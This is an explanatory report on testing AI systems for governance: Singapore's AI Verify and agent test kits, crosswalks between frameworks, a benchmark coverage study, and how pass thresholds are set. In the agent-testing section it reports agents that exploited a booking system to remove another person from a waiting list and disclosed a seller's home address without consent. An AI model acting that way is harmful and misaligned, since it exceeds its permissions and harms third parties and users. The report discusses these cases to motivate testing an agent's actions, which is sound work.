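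The toolkit combines the sizes of these values across all predictions to rank the features. Its other two methods show how predictions change as one feature changes. A partial dependence plot gives everyone in the data the same income, averages the predictions and repeats this for other incomes. The accumulated local effects method adds up the changes in the predictions over many small intervals of income. All these methods have faults, and even where they work well, they show only what drives a model's predictions, not whether a rejected borrower received an explanation.

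To test robustness, the software compares the model's accuracy on the original test data with its accuracy on an altered copy. It alters tables of data with a boundary attack, an algorithm that searches for small changes to an input that will make the model give a different answer. It alters images with corruptions such as blur. COMPL-AI's misspelled questions serve a similar purpose, but typos are more or less random, while a boundary attack searches for the model's weak points.

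### No pass mark

The AI Verify Foundation's leaflet *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit* states that AI Verify sets no ethical standards and has "no pass or fail". The toolkit checks a company's claims about its own system. If a lender claims that its error rates for men and women differ by less than 2 percentage points, the toolkit can test that claim, but it does not determine whether a 2-point difference is acceptable.

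According to FPF, IMDA left thresholds out of the first version because AI, its uses and the methods for testing it were all changing quickly. IMDA planned to collect thresholds for particular contexts as more companies used the tool. FPF also describes Singapore as a small country that expects to adapt to international AI rules more than to set them, and a national pass mark could have clashed with whatever the EU later required. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) adds that no single baseline could suit every application, since a medical diagnosis tool has to be more accurate than one that answers general customer enquiries, and concludes that each organisation must set its own threshold.

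The sample report, which covers an invented company's model for predicting which borrowers will default, gives no verdict. Its summary page shows that 3 of 3 technical tests were "successfully run", which means only that the software finished, though a hurried reader could easily take it for three passes. The company answered "Yes" to 32 of the 85 process checks, "No" to 29 and "Not Applicable" to 24.

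In the robustness test, the model's accuracy fell from 50% on the original data to 26% on the altered data. The report describes the drop as large and suggests adding noise to the training data. It does not comment on the starting accuracy, although the model chooses between two answers and a coin toss would also be right about half the time. The explainability chart lists gender and race among the eight features behind the model's predictions. The report advises the company to consider sharing the list with stakeholders, or grouping the features into broader categories if the details are confidential, but a regulator would probably first ask why a credit model uses race.

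Leaving the judgment to the company is reasonable for a voluntary tool, but it means that an AI Verify report is not in itself a sign of quality. The invented company could truthfully advertise that it had tested its model with the government's toolkit. Companies also have some control over what readers see. The AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works* explains that users first design the report they want, and that design determines which tests and checks they need to complete. The foundation limits this control with standard templates and a rule that only unmodified reports produced according to the testing framework count as AI Verify reports.

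### Three model frameworks and their test kits

AI Verify grew out of Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, a set of voluntary recommendations for companies that use AI. According to FPF, the framework's two guiding principles are that decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and that AI systems should put human well-being first. The recommendations cover internal governance, the level of human involvement in decisions, operations, and communication with the people affected. For example, a company decides how closely people should supervise a system by weighing the likelihood and severity of harm.

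Much of this guidance reappears in AI Verify as checks that a company can document. Advice on clear roles became checks under the principle of accountability, and advice on human involvement became checks under human agency and oversight. The government has since extended its guidance twice, to generative AI and to agents, and new testing material followed each time.

| Kind of AI | Guidance | Testing material |
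|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Model AI Governance Framework, 2019, revised 2020 | AI Verify, May 2022 |
| Generative | Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI, 2024 | Project Moonshot; AI Verify checklist update, May 2025; starter kit for language-model applications, January 2026 |
| Agents | Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, January 2026 | Starter kit for agents, October 2026 |

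The original toolkit could not test generative AI, so the foundation built Project Moonshot. This open-source toolkit runs benchmarks on language models and supports red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful or forbidden outputs. The May 2025 update added Moonshot's results to the checklist as evidence for safety, robustness and fairness, and added process checks on subjects such as tracing the origin of AI-generated content. IMDA published the update with a new crosswalk to NIST's framework.

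The January 2026 starter kit covers whole applications, such as a company's customer service chatbot, because those are what the public uses. It expands on testing and assurance, one of the nine dimensions of the generative AI framework, and gives practical methods for two outcomes in the AI Verify checklist, regular safety testing and testing for bias. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks*, an earlier draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The final version added bias in decision-making.

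A company using the kit identifies the relevant risks, sets its thresholds, runs the tests and assesses the results. Testers begin with the application's overall output. If that falls short, they examine components such as the input and output filters. To test for bias, they compare outcomes across groups or change one attribute and see whether the decision changes. An employer could, for instance, submit the same CV under a man's name and a woman's name. These bias tests partly make up for the generative AI checklist's lack of attention to sensitive characteristics.

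IMDA recommends public benchmarks for some risks but none for bias or data leakage, because the right test depends too much on the application. When the kit came out, its benchmarks for Singapore's law, general facts and undesirable content were still in development.

### Testing what an agent does on the way

Singapore launched its framework for AI agents on 22 January 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) lists its four dimensions: assessing and limiting risks in advance, making people meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to act responsibly. The AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library* records a May 2026 update that added case studies.

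The matching test kit followed on 14 October. As reported in AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026), it has four steps:

1. Identify the risks.
2. Design the tests.
3. Analyse the test results and the logs of what the agent did.
4. Keep monitoring the agent and retest it.

The kit for language-model applications dealt mainly with testing before release, while the agent kit makes monitoring a separate step. Testers examine the agent's actions throughout a task as well as its final output. Chee (2026) reports in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* that they check which tools the agent used, what information it accessed, what decisions it made, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

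Recent incidents explain the interest in testing an agent's actions. One agent, asked to book a gym class in Australia, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waiting list. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place might have recorded a success. Another agent, handling a sale on Facebook Marketplace, gave the seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without the seller's knowledge. In both cases the fault was in how the agent pursued the task, and only a record of its actions would reveal it.

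A tester can't tell whether an agent exceeded its permissions unless the company has specified them beforehand. Specifying them is part of limiting risks in advance, as the framework advises, so a process check supplies the standard for a technical test. The standards may soon change. CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that, a week before the kit's launch, a senior minister of state said the government was reviewing its frameworks to keep up with more autonomous agents.

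### Do process checks reward paperwork?

AI Verify arguably makes it easy to look responsible. The employer earned its first "Yes" by writing a policy that nobody had to follow, and a consultant could produce dozens of such documents without changing how the company treats any applicant. A company that takes the checklist seriously and honestly answers "No" might even look worse than a competitor with a well-documented "Yes". The World Privacy Forum's *Risky Analysis*, a review of AI governance tools from around the world, warns that incomplete or ineffective tools can create "a false sense of confidence".

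Defenders of process checks can reply that accountability isn't a property of a model. Two banks could use identical copies of a credit model. One might have named a person to handle complaints, kept records of past decisions and learned how to switch the model off, while the other had done none of this. Every technical test of the model would give the same result for both banks, but only the first would be accountable in any ordinary sense. NIST recognises this limit in its outline for a standard on AI testing, which will distinguish objectives that suit testing from those that need other methods of evaluation.

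Evidence from outside the model is necessary, but that doesn't justify accepting a policy document as proof. People can test organisations too. A bank can practise switching off its model, or an auditor can slip some wrong decisions into a reviewer's queue and count how many the reviewer catches. Some items in IMDA's checklist already come close to such tests. Under accountability, companies should measure how often they carry out the recommendations that follow security checks and incidents. Under transparency, the evidence that users know they are dealing with AI can include interviews with people who have tried the system. These items are much harder to satisfy with paperwork alone than item 1.1.1.

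Records of past actions are also better evidence than statements of intention. A log of staff overriding a model shows that they could intervene and did, while a manual shows only that they were supposed to. IMDA accepts records for some items and statements of intention for others, and the totals in an AI Verify report count each "Yes" equally. An external auditor, one of the framework's intended users, could tell the two apart by asking for the records behind each answer. Singapore has also moved towards measurement since 2025. The AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes a pilot that paired companies using generative AI with specialist testing firms, and the foundation now accredits testing firms.

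One of the most useful documents for checking whether the employer keeps its promise to treat applicants fairly would be a file of complaints from rejected applicants, showing who answered them, how long it took and how many decisions changed. Neither the classifier's error rates nor the complaints policy includes this information.

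## Mapping tests to frameworks, and frameworks to each other

Suppose the employer has worked through Singapore's AI Verify checklist, and an American customer then asks whether the employer follows NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. To help organizations avoid starting again, governments and standards bodies publish crosswalks, which are tables that match the items of one framework to those of another. Researchers also map tests to a framework to see how much of it they cover. In both cases, a match reflects someone's judgment that two things are related, but readers often take it to mean more.

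### Matching AI Verify to NIST's framework

In October 2023, NIST and IMDA, the Singaporean agency behind AI Verify, published a crosswalk (NIST, 2023). The left column lists the 19 categories into which NIST divides its four functions, and the right column gives the numbers of related AI Verify items. The row for Govern 5, for example, covers "robust engagement with relevant AI actors", meaning people and organisations with an active part in a system's life, such as those who deploy it. It lists nine references under seven of AI Verify's 11 principles, with three to fairness and one each to transparency, safety, robustness, data governance, accountability and inclusive growth. A reference with three numbers, such as Accountability 9.1.1, is to a single process, while one with two, such as Fairness 7.2, includes every process under that heading.

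The matches are many-to-many. Govern 5 matches nine references, and one of them, Accountability 9.1.1, also matches six other categories, including Govern 4, on an organisation's attitude to risk. The think tank FPF attributes this to the two documents' different purposes, since NIST wrote a framework for managing risk and IMDA wrote one for testing systems and the practices around them.

NIST and IMDA left AI Verify's technical tests out of the crosswalk because NIST's framework had no testing toolkit to match them to. But FPF points out that NIST's suggested actions under Measure 2.9 include explaining a system through the importance of its features, and that AI Verify's explainability test calculates feature importance. A lender that follows NIST's framework could therefore file its test results under Measure 2.9, even though the crosswalk doesn't connect the two.

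IMDA's *Crosswalk Between NIST AI Risk Management Framework and AI Verify* (2025) covers NIST's Generative AI Profile, a 2024 supplement that suggests actions for managing the risks of generative AI. This table is much more detailed, with 212 rows, one for each suggested action. It does include technical tests, but only in 11 rows, all under the Measure function. For instance, IMDA matches an action on fairness to item 7.2.1, under which a company runs benchmarks and red teaming for output that could harm individuals or groups. The other 201 rows cite only process checks. One of these, Accountability 9.10.1, is whether the company has a way to collect feedback from outsiders before and after a system's release. It appears in 19 rows, so a company that took the matches at face value could mark 19 of NIST's actions as done by answering "Yes" to this one check.

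The 2023 table no longer matches the current checklist because IMDA renumbered many items in May 2025. Some of the old numbers, such as Transparency 1.2.4, have disappeared, and others now belong to different items. For example, the 2023 table cites Explainability 2.1, which must have been a process check, since the table left out technical tests. In the current checklist, 2.1 is a technical test, and the process check on explainability is 2.2. A company that used the old table with the new checklist would collect the wrong evidence.

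### TEVV-Athlon

NIST has since drafted its own guidance on testing, the TEVV-Athlon framework of August 2026. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, lists its four stages. For the employer's shortlisting classifier they might go like this:

1. Articulate and organise. The employer writes down what it needs to know, such as whether equally qualified women and men have the same chance of reaching the shortlist.
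2. Define and construct. It chooses measures and builds the tests, perhaps asking several recruiters to judge afresh which past applicants were qualified.
3. Apply and measure. It runs the tests and collects the data.
4. Synthesise and interrogate. It works out what the results support and what it failed to test, and then decides whether to use the classifier.

In NIST's summary of the draft, testers use "Events" and "Tools" to produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure. NIST took comments on the draft until 6 October 2026.

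Marks, a risk consultant, considers the lack of a standard list of tests a strength. Marks has seen organisations become very good at showing that they completed an assessment without showing that they assessed the right risk. The draft also warns of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure can stop being a good measure when it becomes a target. A developer who tunes a system to one benchmark may raise the score but learn little about how the system will perform in use.

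This flexibility can make suppliers hard to compare, because two employers could follow all four stages conscientiously and get results that have nothing in common. TEVV-Athlon also does not fill the gap that NIST and IMDA encountered in 2023, since it contains no specific tests to compare with AI Verify's.

### Does meeting one framework mean meeting another?

A crosswalk between two frameworks rarely shows that meeting one is enough to meet the other. A company that meets framework A therefore usually can't conclude that it meets framework B just because a crosswalk maps A to B.

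Even the claim to meet A needs care. A "Yes" in AI Verify is only the company's own answer about one system, while several of NIST's categories concern the whole organisation. Govern 1, for example, covers risk policies "across the organization". An employer that completes the checklist for the classifier it uses to shortlist job applicants has shown nothing about its HR chatbot.

The weaker premise is that A maps to B. *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan, 2024) sets out NIST's method for mapping documents on cybersecurity and privacy. It defines a crosswalk as a statement that two items are related, without specifying how. The items might be equivalent or merely overlap, or one might be a prerequisite for the other. For mappings that need to support stronger conclusions, it offers a stricter style that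 uses relations from set theory. The right-hand column below adds what each relation would mean for the company's argument.

| Relation between A and B | Does meeting A mean meeting B? |
|---|---|
| Equal: A and B have the same content | Yes |
| Superset: A contains everything in B and more | Yes |
| Subset: B contains everything in A and more | Only in part |
| Intersection: each contains something the other lacks | Only in part |
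| No relationship | No |

The company's conclusion follows only in the first two rows, and the AI Verify crosswalks don't record which row applies. When several items of A match one item of B, the company also needs to show that those items together cover all of the item in B. Even a mapping that labels A as supporting B doesn't establish the conclusion, because Scarfone and colleagues use "supports" for items that help achieve another "in whole or in part".

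A chain of mappings is less reliable than a single mapping, because if A covers part of B, and B covers part of C, A and C may have nothing in common. Scarfone and colleagues warn against assuming that A supports B in the same way that B supports C. A company would be making this assumption if it used one mapping to get from AI Verify to NIST's framework and another to get from there to an ISO standard.

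The argument can also fail when every answer is honest and every match is sound. AI Verify Foundation's *Crosswalk* (2024) matches AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Suppose the employer completes every AI Verify item in that table and tells a customer that it meets the standard. The table covers only the controls in the standard's Annex A, which range from AI policies to dealings with suppliers. It omits all the main clauses, which an organisation must also meet to conform. One of these, clause 8.3, covers the treatment of identified risks. That clause does appear in a crosswalk that Microsoft supplied and NIST hosts, which matches ISO/IEC 42001 to NIST's framework. The employer may have treated its risks properly, but the AI Verify table gives the customer no reason to think so.

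Publishers describe crosswalks differently. When IMDA announced the 2023 table, it stated in a heading that the two frameworks "are aligned". NIST is more cautious. Its *Crosswalk Documents* page lists tables for guidance from Japan, South Korea and elsewhere, and NIST warns there that a listing does not imply "that either resource comprehensively covers the contents of the other". Before listing a table, NIST's staff check that it reflects the AI RMF accurately, which is much less demanding than checking that one framework can replace the other.

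### The case for crosswalks

Crosswalks exist mainly to save work. According to the AI Verify Foundation, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, presented the May 2025 table as a way to help businesses operating in both countries meet their AI safety obligations. For example, Data Governance 8.2.1 calls for a record of where a system's data came from and how it has changed, and IMDA matches it to seven of NIST's suggested actions. A company that keeps one good record can check it first for all seven and may have little to add.

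Scarfone and colleagues claim a smaller saving. They write that mappings without a stated relation save people "a little time" by pointing them to material that might be relevant, but that people still have to read both documents. Better tables are possible but take more work. Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) ISO 42001* (2026) names a relation for each part of the standard and enters "no relationship" where nothing matches.

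In *PASTA*, Yang, Kim and Yoon (2026) examined ten commercial AI governance platforms and found that those based on questionnaires made users duplicate work by completing a separate form for every regulation. In their tool, also called PASTA, a user describes the system once, and a language model compares the description with five laws and bills, including the EU AI Act and Colorado's AI law. The comparison takes under two minutes and costs about $3. Twelve practitioners who tried the tool took 28 minutes on average to write the description.

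PASTA's scores for how badly a system violates a provision had a rank correlation of 0.63 with experts' scores, where 1 would mean identical rankings. That is accurate enough to show a small team where to look, but not to determine whether a system is lawful. The design is still sounder than inferring compliance with one framework from compliance with another, because it reuses the system's description but makes a new judgement for each law. An employer can use a crosswalk in the same way, by finding the NIST category that matches its AI Verify documents and then checking whether the documents satisfy it.

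### How much of a framework do benchmarks cover?

A crosswalk shows which items of two frameworks are related. A coverage study compares a set of tests with a framework to find the parts that none of the tests measure. COMPL-AI's developers identified some of these gaps for the EU AI Act when they found no benchmark for explainability or corrigibility. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) is mainly a coverage study. It checks coverage of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which lists 13 capabilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, and nine propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact).

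The researchers went through public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and listed 23 benchmarks that these companies used. They selected five and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of questions written by experts. The six benchmarks contained 194,955 questions in total. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then labeled every question with the capabilities and propensities it tested, from a list of 22, and a question could have several labels.

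To check the model, the researchers had experts label 597 of the questions by hand. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well the model's labels agreed with the experts'. Kappa is 0 when two labellers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Gemini scored 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, higher than GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Hallucination dominated the results. The last column below is calculated from the paper's counts.

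| Benchmark | Subject | Questions | Share marked as testing hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | General knowledge | 115,700 | 77% |
| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 | 7% |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 | 83% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Difficult reasoning | 6,511 | 36% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 2,500 | 74% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 790 | 93% |

The average of the six shares is 61.6%, which is the paper's headline figure. Averaging in this way stops MMLU, with 59% of all the questions, from swamping the rest. The same calculation gives 31.2% for unreliable performance and 17.2% for discriminatory bias. (The paper describes these as shares of the questions relevant to regulation, but its counts reproduce them as shares of all questions.)

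Few questions covered dangerous capabilities. The model found 31 on cyberattacks, 17 on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 5 on autonomy. It found none on evading human oversight, self-replication, self-improvement or carrying out AI research autonomously. It also found none on the propensities to collude with other AI systems or come into conflict with them.

### What the counts can support

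The large numbers are less reliable than they look. Prandi and colleagues acknowledge that most of the MMLU questions count as tests of hallucination only because a wrong answer to a factual question is a false statement. But a model that picks the wrong date for a treaty may just not know the date, which is different from inventing a treaty. Also, 115,700 is far more questions than anyone uses to score a model. MMLU's test set has about 14,000 questions, and the larger number matches the full public download, which includes nearly 100,000 meant for training.

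Other categories have similar problems. The paper counts 9,502 questions on handling several kinds of media, but most of them only mention something visual in text, like a geometry problem that describes its diagram. It also counts 1,852 questions in Humanity's Last Exam as tests of whether a model tends to use its capabilities harmfully, and the same number as tests of hallucination, probably because Gemini gave both labels to the same questions in bulk. Prandi and colleagues take the harmful-use count as a sign that the exam's designers gave harmful use a high priority, but it is hard to see how an expert-level question could show what a model would do with its knowledge.

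The paper then groups the categories under the four systemic risks in the code of practice. The code doesn't link its categories to its risks, so the researchers had to draw the links themselves, and like the company with a crosswalk, they treated a related category as evidence of coverage. They report that 88.2% of the questions bear on harmful manipulation, against 1.7% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, 0.8% for cyberattacks and 0.4% for loss of control. But they reach 88.2% by treating hallucination and bias as components of manipulation and adding up the counts, so a question with two labels counts twice. Only 642 questions, or 0.3%, test whether a model can manipulate, persuade or deceive.

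The zeros are more believable, although the check on the labelling gives them little support. Gemini found only 31 questions on cyberattacks in the whole collection, so a sample of 597 would probably contain none on that topic or on anything rarer. The good agreement with the experts therefore comes from common categories such as hallucination and bias, and it can't show whether Gemini would recognise a question about evading oversight. Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would hold even with a lot of labelling error, and they are probably right, because exam questions are unlikely to test for self-replication.

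A more serious limit is the choice of benchmarks. The study left out the evaluations that developers run privately or commission from specialists such as METR and Apollo Research. Prandi and colleagues reply that they wanted to compare the code with what companies use as public evidence, which doesn't include confidential tests. That is fair, but the final six benchmarks also omit SecureBio, which OpenAI and Anthropic both used and which is on the paper's own list of benchmarks from company documents. The study also excluded coding benchmarks as largely unrelated to safety, although the ability to write software is surely relevant to whether a model could carry out AI research. Six benchmarks are therefore not enough to show that companies' disclosed practices leave "massive blind spots", as the paper concludes. There is good support for its narrower conclusion that a developer can't demonstrate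 it has assessed the code's systemic risks by citing scores on these public benchmarks alone.

Counting questions also favours tests that contain thousands of them. Testing whether an agent can copy itself to another machine requires running it in a contained environment, and a suite of such tests might have only ten tasks. Those ten would make up about 0.005% of the collection but provide far more evidence about self-replication than the other 194,955 questions combined.

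## Thresholds: who decides what score is good enough

Even a benchmark that covered every item in a framework would produce only scores. Suppose a chatbot answers 98% of test questions safely. It passes if the pass mark is 97% and fails if the mark is 99%. Without a pass mark, it does neither. Choosing the mark means deciding how much harm to accept. For a service that sends 12,000 answers a day, a mark of 97% allows up to 360 unsafe answers a day.

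Who makes that choice varies from field to field.

| Who sets the threshold | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | AI Verify reports results with no pass mark | Each reader has to supply a verdict |
| The company | Banks set limits for their own models, as frontier AI developers do for dangerous capabilities | The company can pick a number it expects to meet |
| A standards body | A technical standard could fix a minimum accuracy for one type of product | One number has to suit every product of that type |
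| A sector regulator | US employment agencies adopted the four-fifths rule for hiring | People borrow the number for other fields |
| The legislature | The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations | Computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do |

The EU's figure triggers extra duties and is not a pass mark. The Act contains no minimum test score for any system.

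### The four-fifths rule

The best-known number in fairness testing comes from American employment law. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement had much to do with the jobs, and both excluded black applicants disproportionately. Lawyers say a practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but falls more heavily on one group. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures to give employers a framework for using tests properly, according to *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the Justice Department. One of the four was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination.

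The guidelines include a simple calculation. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the employer selects, and the rule compares each group with the most successful one:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest group's selection rate

The agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The classifier that accepted 45 of 100 applicants from group A and 24 of 100 from group B has a ratio of 0.24 / 0.45, or 0.53. It would have to accept 36 applicants from group B to reach 0.8.

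The guidelines treat 0.8 as a rule of thumb. A lower ratio may mean little when the numbers are small. If each group has ten applicants and an employer accepts five from the first and three from the second, the ratio is 0.6. Accepting one more person from the second group raises it to 0.8. A higher ratio can count as adverse impact if the difference is statistically and practically significant. An employer that accepts 900 of 1,000 people from one group and 800 of 1,000 from another has a ratio of 0.89, but chance would almost never produce a gap that large.

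A low ratio also does not settle a lawsuit under Title VII, the federal law on job discrimination. The person suing must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

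The ratio of 0.53 is relevant only to the first stage. In that example, 50 people in group A and 20 in group B were qualified, so a classifier that made no mistakes would have a ratio of 0.40, even further below the threshold. The employer's defence would depend on whether "qualified" really meant able to do the job.

Federal agencies may soon stop using the rule. In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the guidelines are unlawful because they allow liability for unequal results alone and push employers towards decisions based on race. It would still accept statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* reports that the federal government's personnel office removed references to the guidelines from its own rules, effective 31 July. The EEOC planned to issue a final rule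 in November that would withdraw its interpretive guidelines from January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC’s Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the plan to the White House for review.

Disparate-impact liability comes from the statute, which the EEOC cannot repeal. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce it, according to the National Law Review. The employer with a ratio of 0.53 could therefore lose the official method of defending its classifier and still be sued.

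### Borrowing 0.8 for other purposes

Fairness libraries compute the same ratio for any classifier, usually under the name "disparate impact", so analysts can easily apply the 0.8 threshold to loans, school admissions or medical care. This has some merit, because the ratio needs no record of who was qualified, is easy to explain, and gives a team with no other threshold a reason to look closer.

The name "disparate impact" is misleading. When a library reports "disparate impact: 0.53", that number covers only part of the first stage of a three-stage American legal test, and it has no official standing under the EU AI Act. Even New York City's audit law for hiring software, which uses a ratio of this kind, sets no passing score.

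The arithmetic is also harder to apply outside hiring. Suppose a lender approves 2% of applicants from one group and 1% from another. The ratio of approval rates is 0.5, which looks terrible. But the lender refuses 98% of the first group and 99% of the second, and the ratio of refusal rates is 0.99. The same decisions can pass or fail depending on which rates the analyst compares. The hiring guidelines specify the selection rate, but in a medical triage system it may not be obvious which outcome is the favourable one.

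A fixed ratio is also easy to satisfy without helping anyone. The employer that accepts 45 people from group A and 24 from group B could reach exactly 0.8 by cutting group A to 30, which would take places from 15 people and give none to group B. So 0.8 is a reasonable prompt to investigate a hiring process but a poor default pass mark for a general toolkit.

### "Appropriate" accuracy and medical devices

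The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and requires their providers to declare that level in the instructions for use. Under Article 9, providers must also test a system against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit its purpose. But the Act lets providers choose the numbers, and the word "appropriate" gives outsiders little basis for checking their choice.

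American medical regulation has a more developed procedure. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. Most went through 510(k), a route for moderate-risk devices. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, in intended use, technology and test performance.

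The threshold here is the performance of an existing product. Suppose a company develops software to detect strokes on brain scans, and an older product finds 90% of them. The company can commit in advance to showing that its software finds at least as many, on scans that weren't used to develop either product. This gives the company and its reviewers a definite standard to argue about, which the word "appropriate" does not. But if reviewers accepted a shortfall of 2 percentage points as equivalent, and each new product was compared with the last, performance could fall by 10 points over five generations without any product failing the test.

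Manufacturers want to retrain AI software after it goes on sale, which raises a further problem. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) describes the FDA's solution, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, submitted along with the device, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will carry out and test each one, and what risks they bring. The plan also sets acceptance criteria, the results that a changed version must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release any change that meets the criteria without a new application, but a change that can't meet them needs a new submission.

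Suppose the stroke company's plan requires a retrained model to find at least 90% of strokes and to clear at least 85% of healthy scans. The new version finds 93% but clears only 82%. The company might argue, perhaps sincerely, that the extra strokes it finds are worth the extra false alarms. Because of the plan, it has to make that argument to the FDA before it can release the new version. The company still proposes the thresholds, but it does so before it knows the results, and the FDA can reject its proposal.

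An earlier version of the guidance, from December 2024, also recommended that manufacturers include their test methods and acceptance criteria in public summaries, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*. A hospital could then see what the manufacturer had promised as well as what it had achieved. But FDA guidance isn't binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach.

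The system still has gaps. In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on what manufacturers of AI devices should submit and how they should manage a device over its lifetime, and it put the final version on its second-tier list for fiscal 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the agency made it a top priority for the coming year.

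The Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any generative AI device, although in March 2026 the FDA gave a "breakthrough" designation to RecovryAI's application for patients. In August the FDA (2026) asked the public how it should evaluate such devices before they go on sale. Acceptance criteria are harder to write for these devices because two good answers to a patient's question may share hardly any words, whereas a scan either shows a stroke or doesn't.

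### Banks set their own limits

Banks have tested statistical models for decades, and in the United States they choose the thresholds themselves. In April 2026 three federal regulators replaced their main 2011 guidance on the subject. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a bank generally validates a model before first using it, by checking that it performs as expected and finding its limits. A bank with an urgent need may start sooner if it takes precautions, such as restricting the model's uses. The people who challenge a model should be expert and objective, and have enough influence to get it changed.

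After that, the bank compares the model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a model predicts that 4% of borrowers will default, and the bank has decided to tolerate a default rate from 3% to 5%. If 6% default, the result is outside the bank's threshold, and the guidance suggests that the model may need adjustment, recalibration or redevelopment. The guidance doesn't say how wide the range should be.

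A bank has good reason to choose a sensible range for this model, because it loses money when borrowers default unexpectedly. It has less reason to worry about people the model wrongly refuses, since most of the harm falls on them and they never appear in the default figures. Thresholds that a company sets for itself probably work best when the model's errors also harm the company.

The guidance has limited scope and force. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank simply for not following it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. It also excludes generative AI and agents. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, says that the agencies plan to ask for information about how banks use both.

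### When 98% does not clear 97%

Fixing a threshold in advance doesn't settle what counts as meeting it. Suppose a company requires its chatbot to answer at least 97% of questions safely, tests it on 500 and finds 490 safe answers, a score of 98%. The 500 questions are only a sample, and another 500 would probably give a slightly different score. A standard method, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% confidence interval from about 96.4% to 98.9%, so the true rate could be below 97%.

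A chatbot whose true rate of safe answers was just under 97% would give at least 490 safe answers out of 500 in about one test in nine. If the company required only an observed score of 97%, or 485 safe answers, the same chatbot would pass 57% of the time.

The intervals for other results divide the possible scores into three ranges:

| Safe answers out of 500 | What the 95% interval shows |
|---|---|
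| 493 or more | The whole interval is above 97% |
| 478 to 492 | The interval includes 97% |
| 477 or fewer | The whole interval is below 97% |

Scores in the middle range are inconclusive, so somebody has to decide who has the burden of proof. A hospital might require the developer to prove that the system is good enough, which would take a score of 493 out of 500. A regulator that wanted to ban the product might have to prove that it isn't good enough, and a score of 478 would then be enough to keep it on sale. The same 97% threshold can therefore mean a required score of 98.6% or 95.6%, depending on who has the burden of proof.

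More questions narrow the middle range. If the chatbot kept scoring 98%, a test with about 1,150 questions would put the whole interval above 97%. A standard that gives a pass mark but no sample size or rule about uncertainty leaves much of the threshold undefined.

### These questions or all questions like them

The value of asking the same 500 questions again depends on what the tester wants to know. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3, February 2026), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two quantities that testers often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

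If the company asks each of its 500 questions 20 times, the chatbot might answer the same 490 safely every time and the other 10 unsafely every time. Its benchmark accuracy would then be 98%, with practically no uncertainty. But the company would have learned nothing more about other questions, so the interval for generalized accuracy would still run from 96.4% to 98.9%.

In another case, every question has the same 2% chance of an unsafe answer each time, so repeats work like new questions. With 10,000 answers, the interval shrinks to between 97.7% and 98.3%, and the chatbot meets the threshold. Real systems are between these two cases, and a tester who reports only the average can't tell which is closer.

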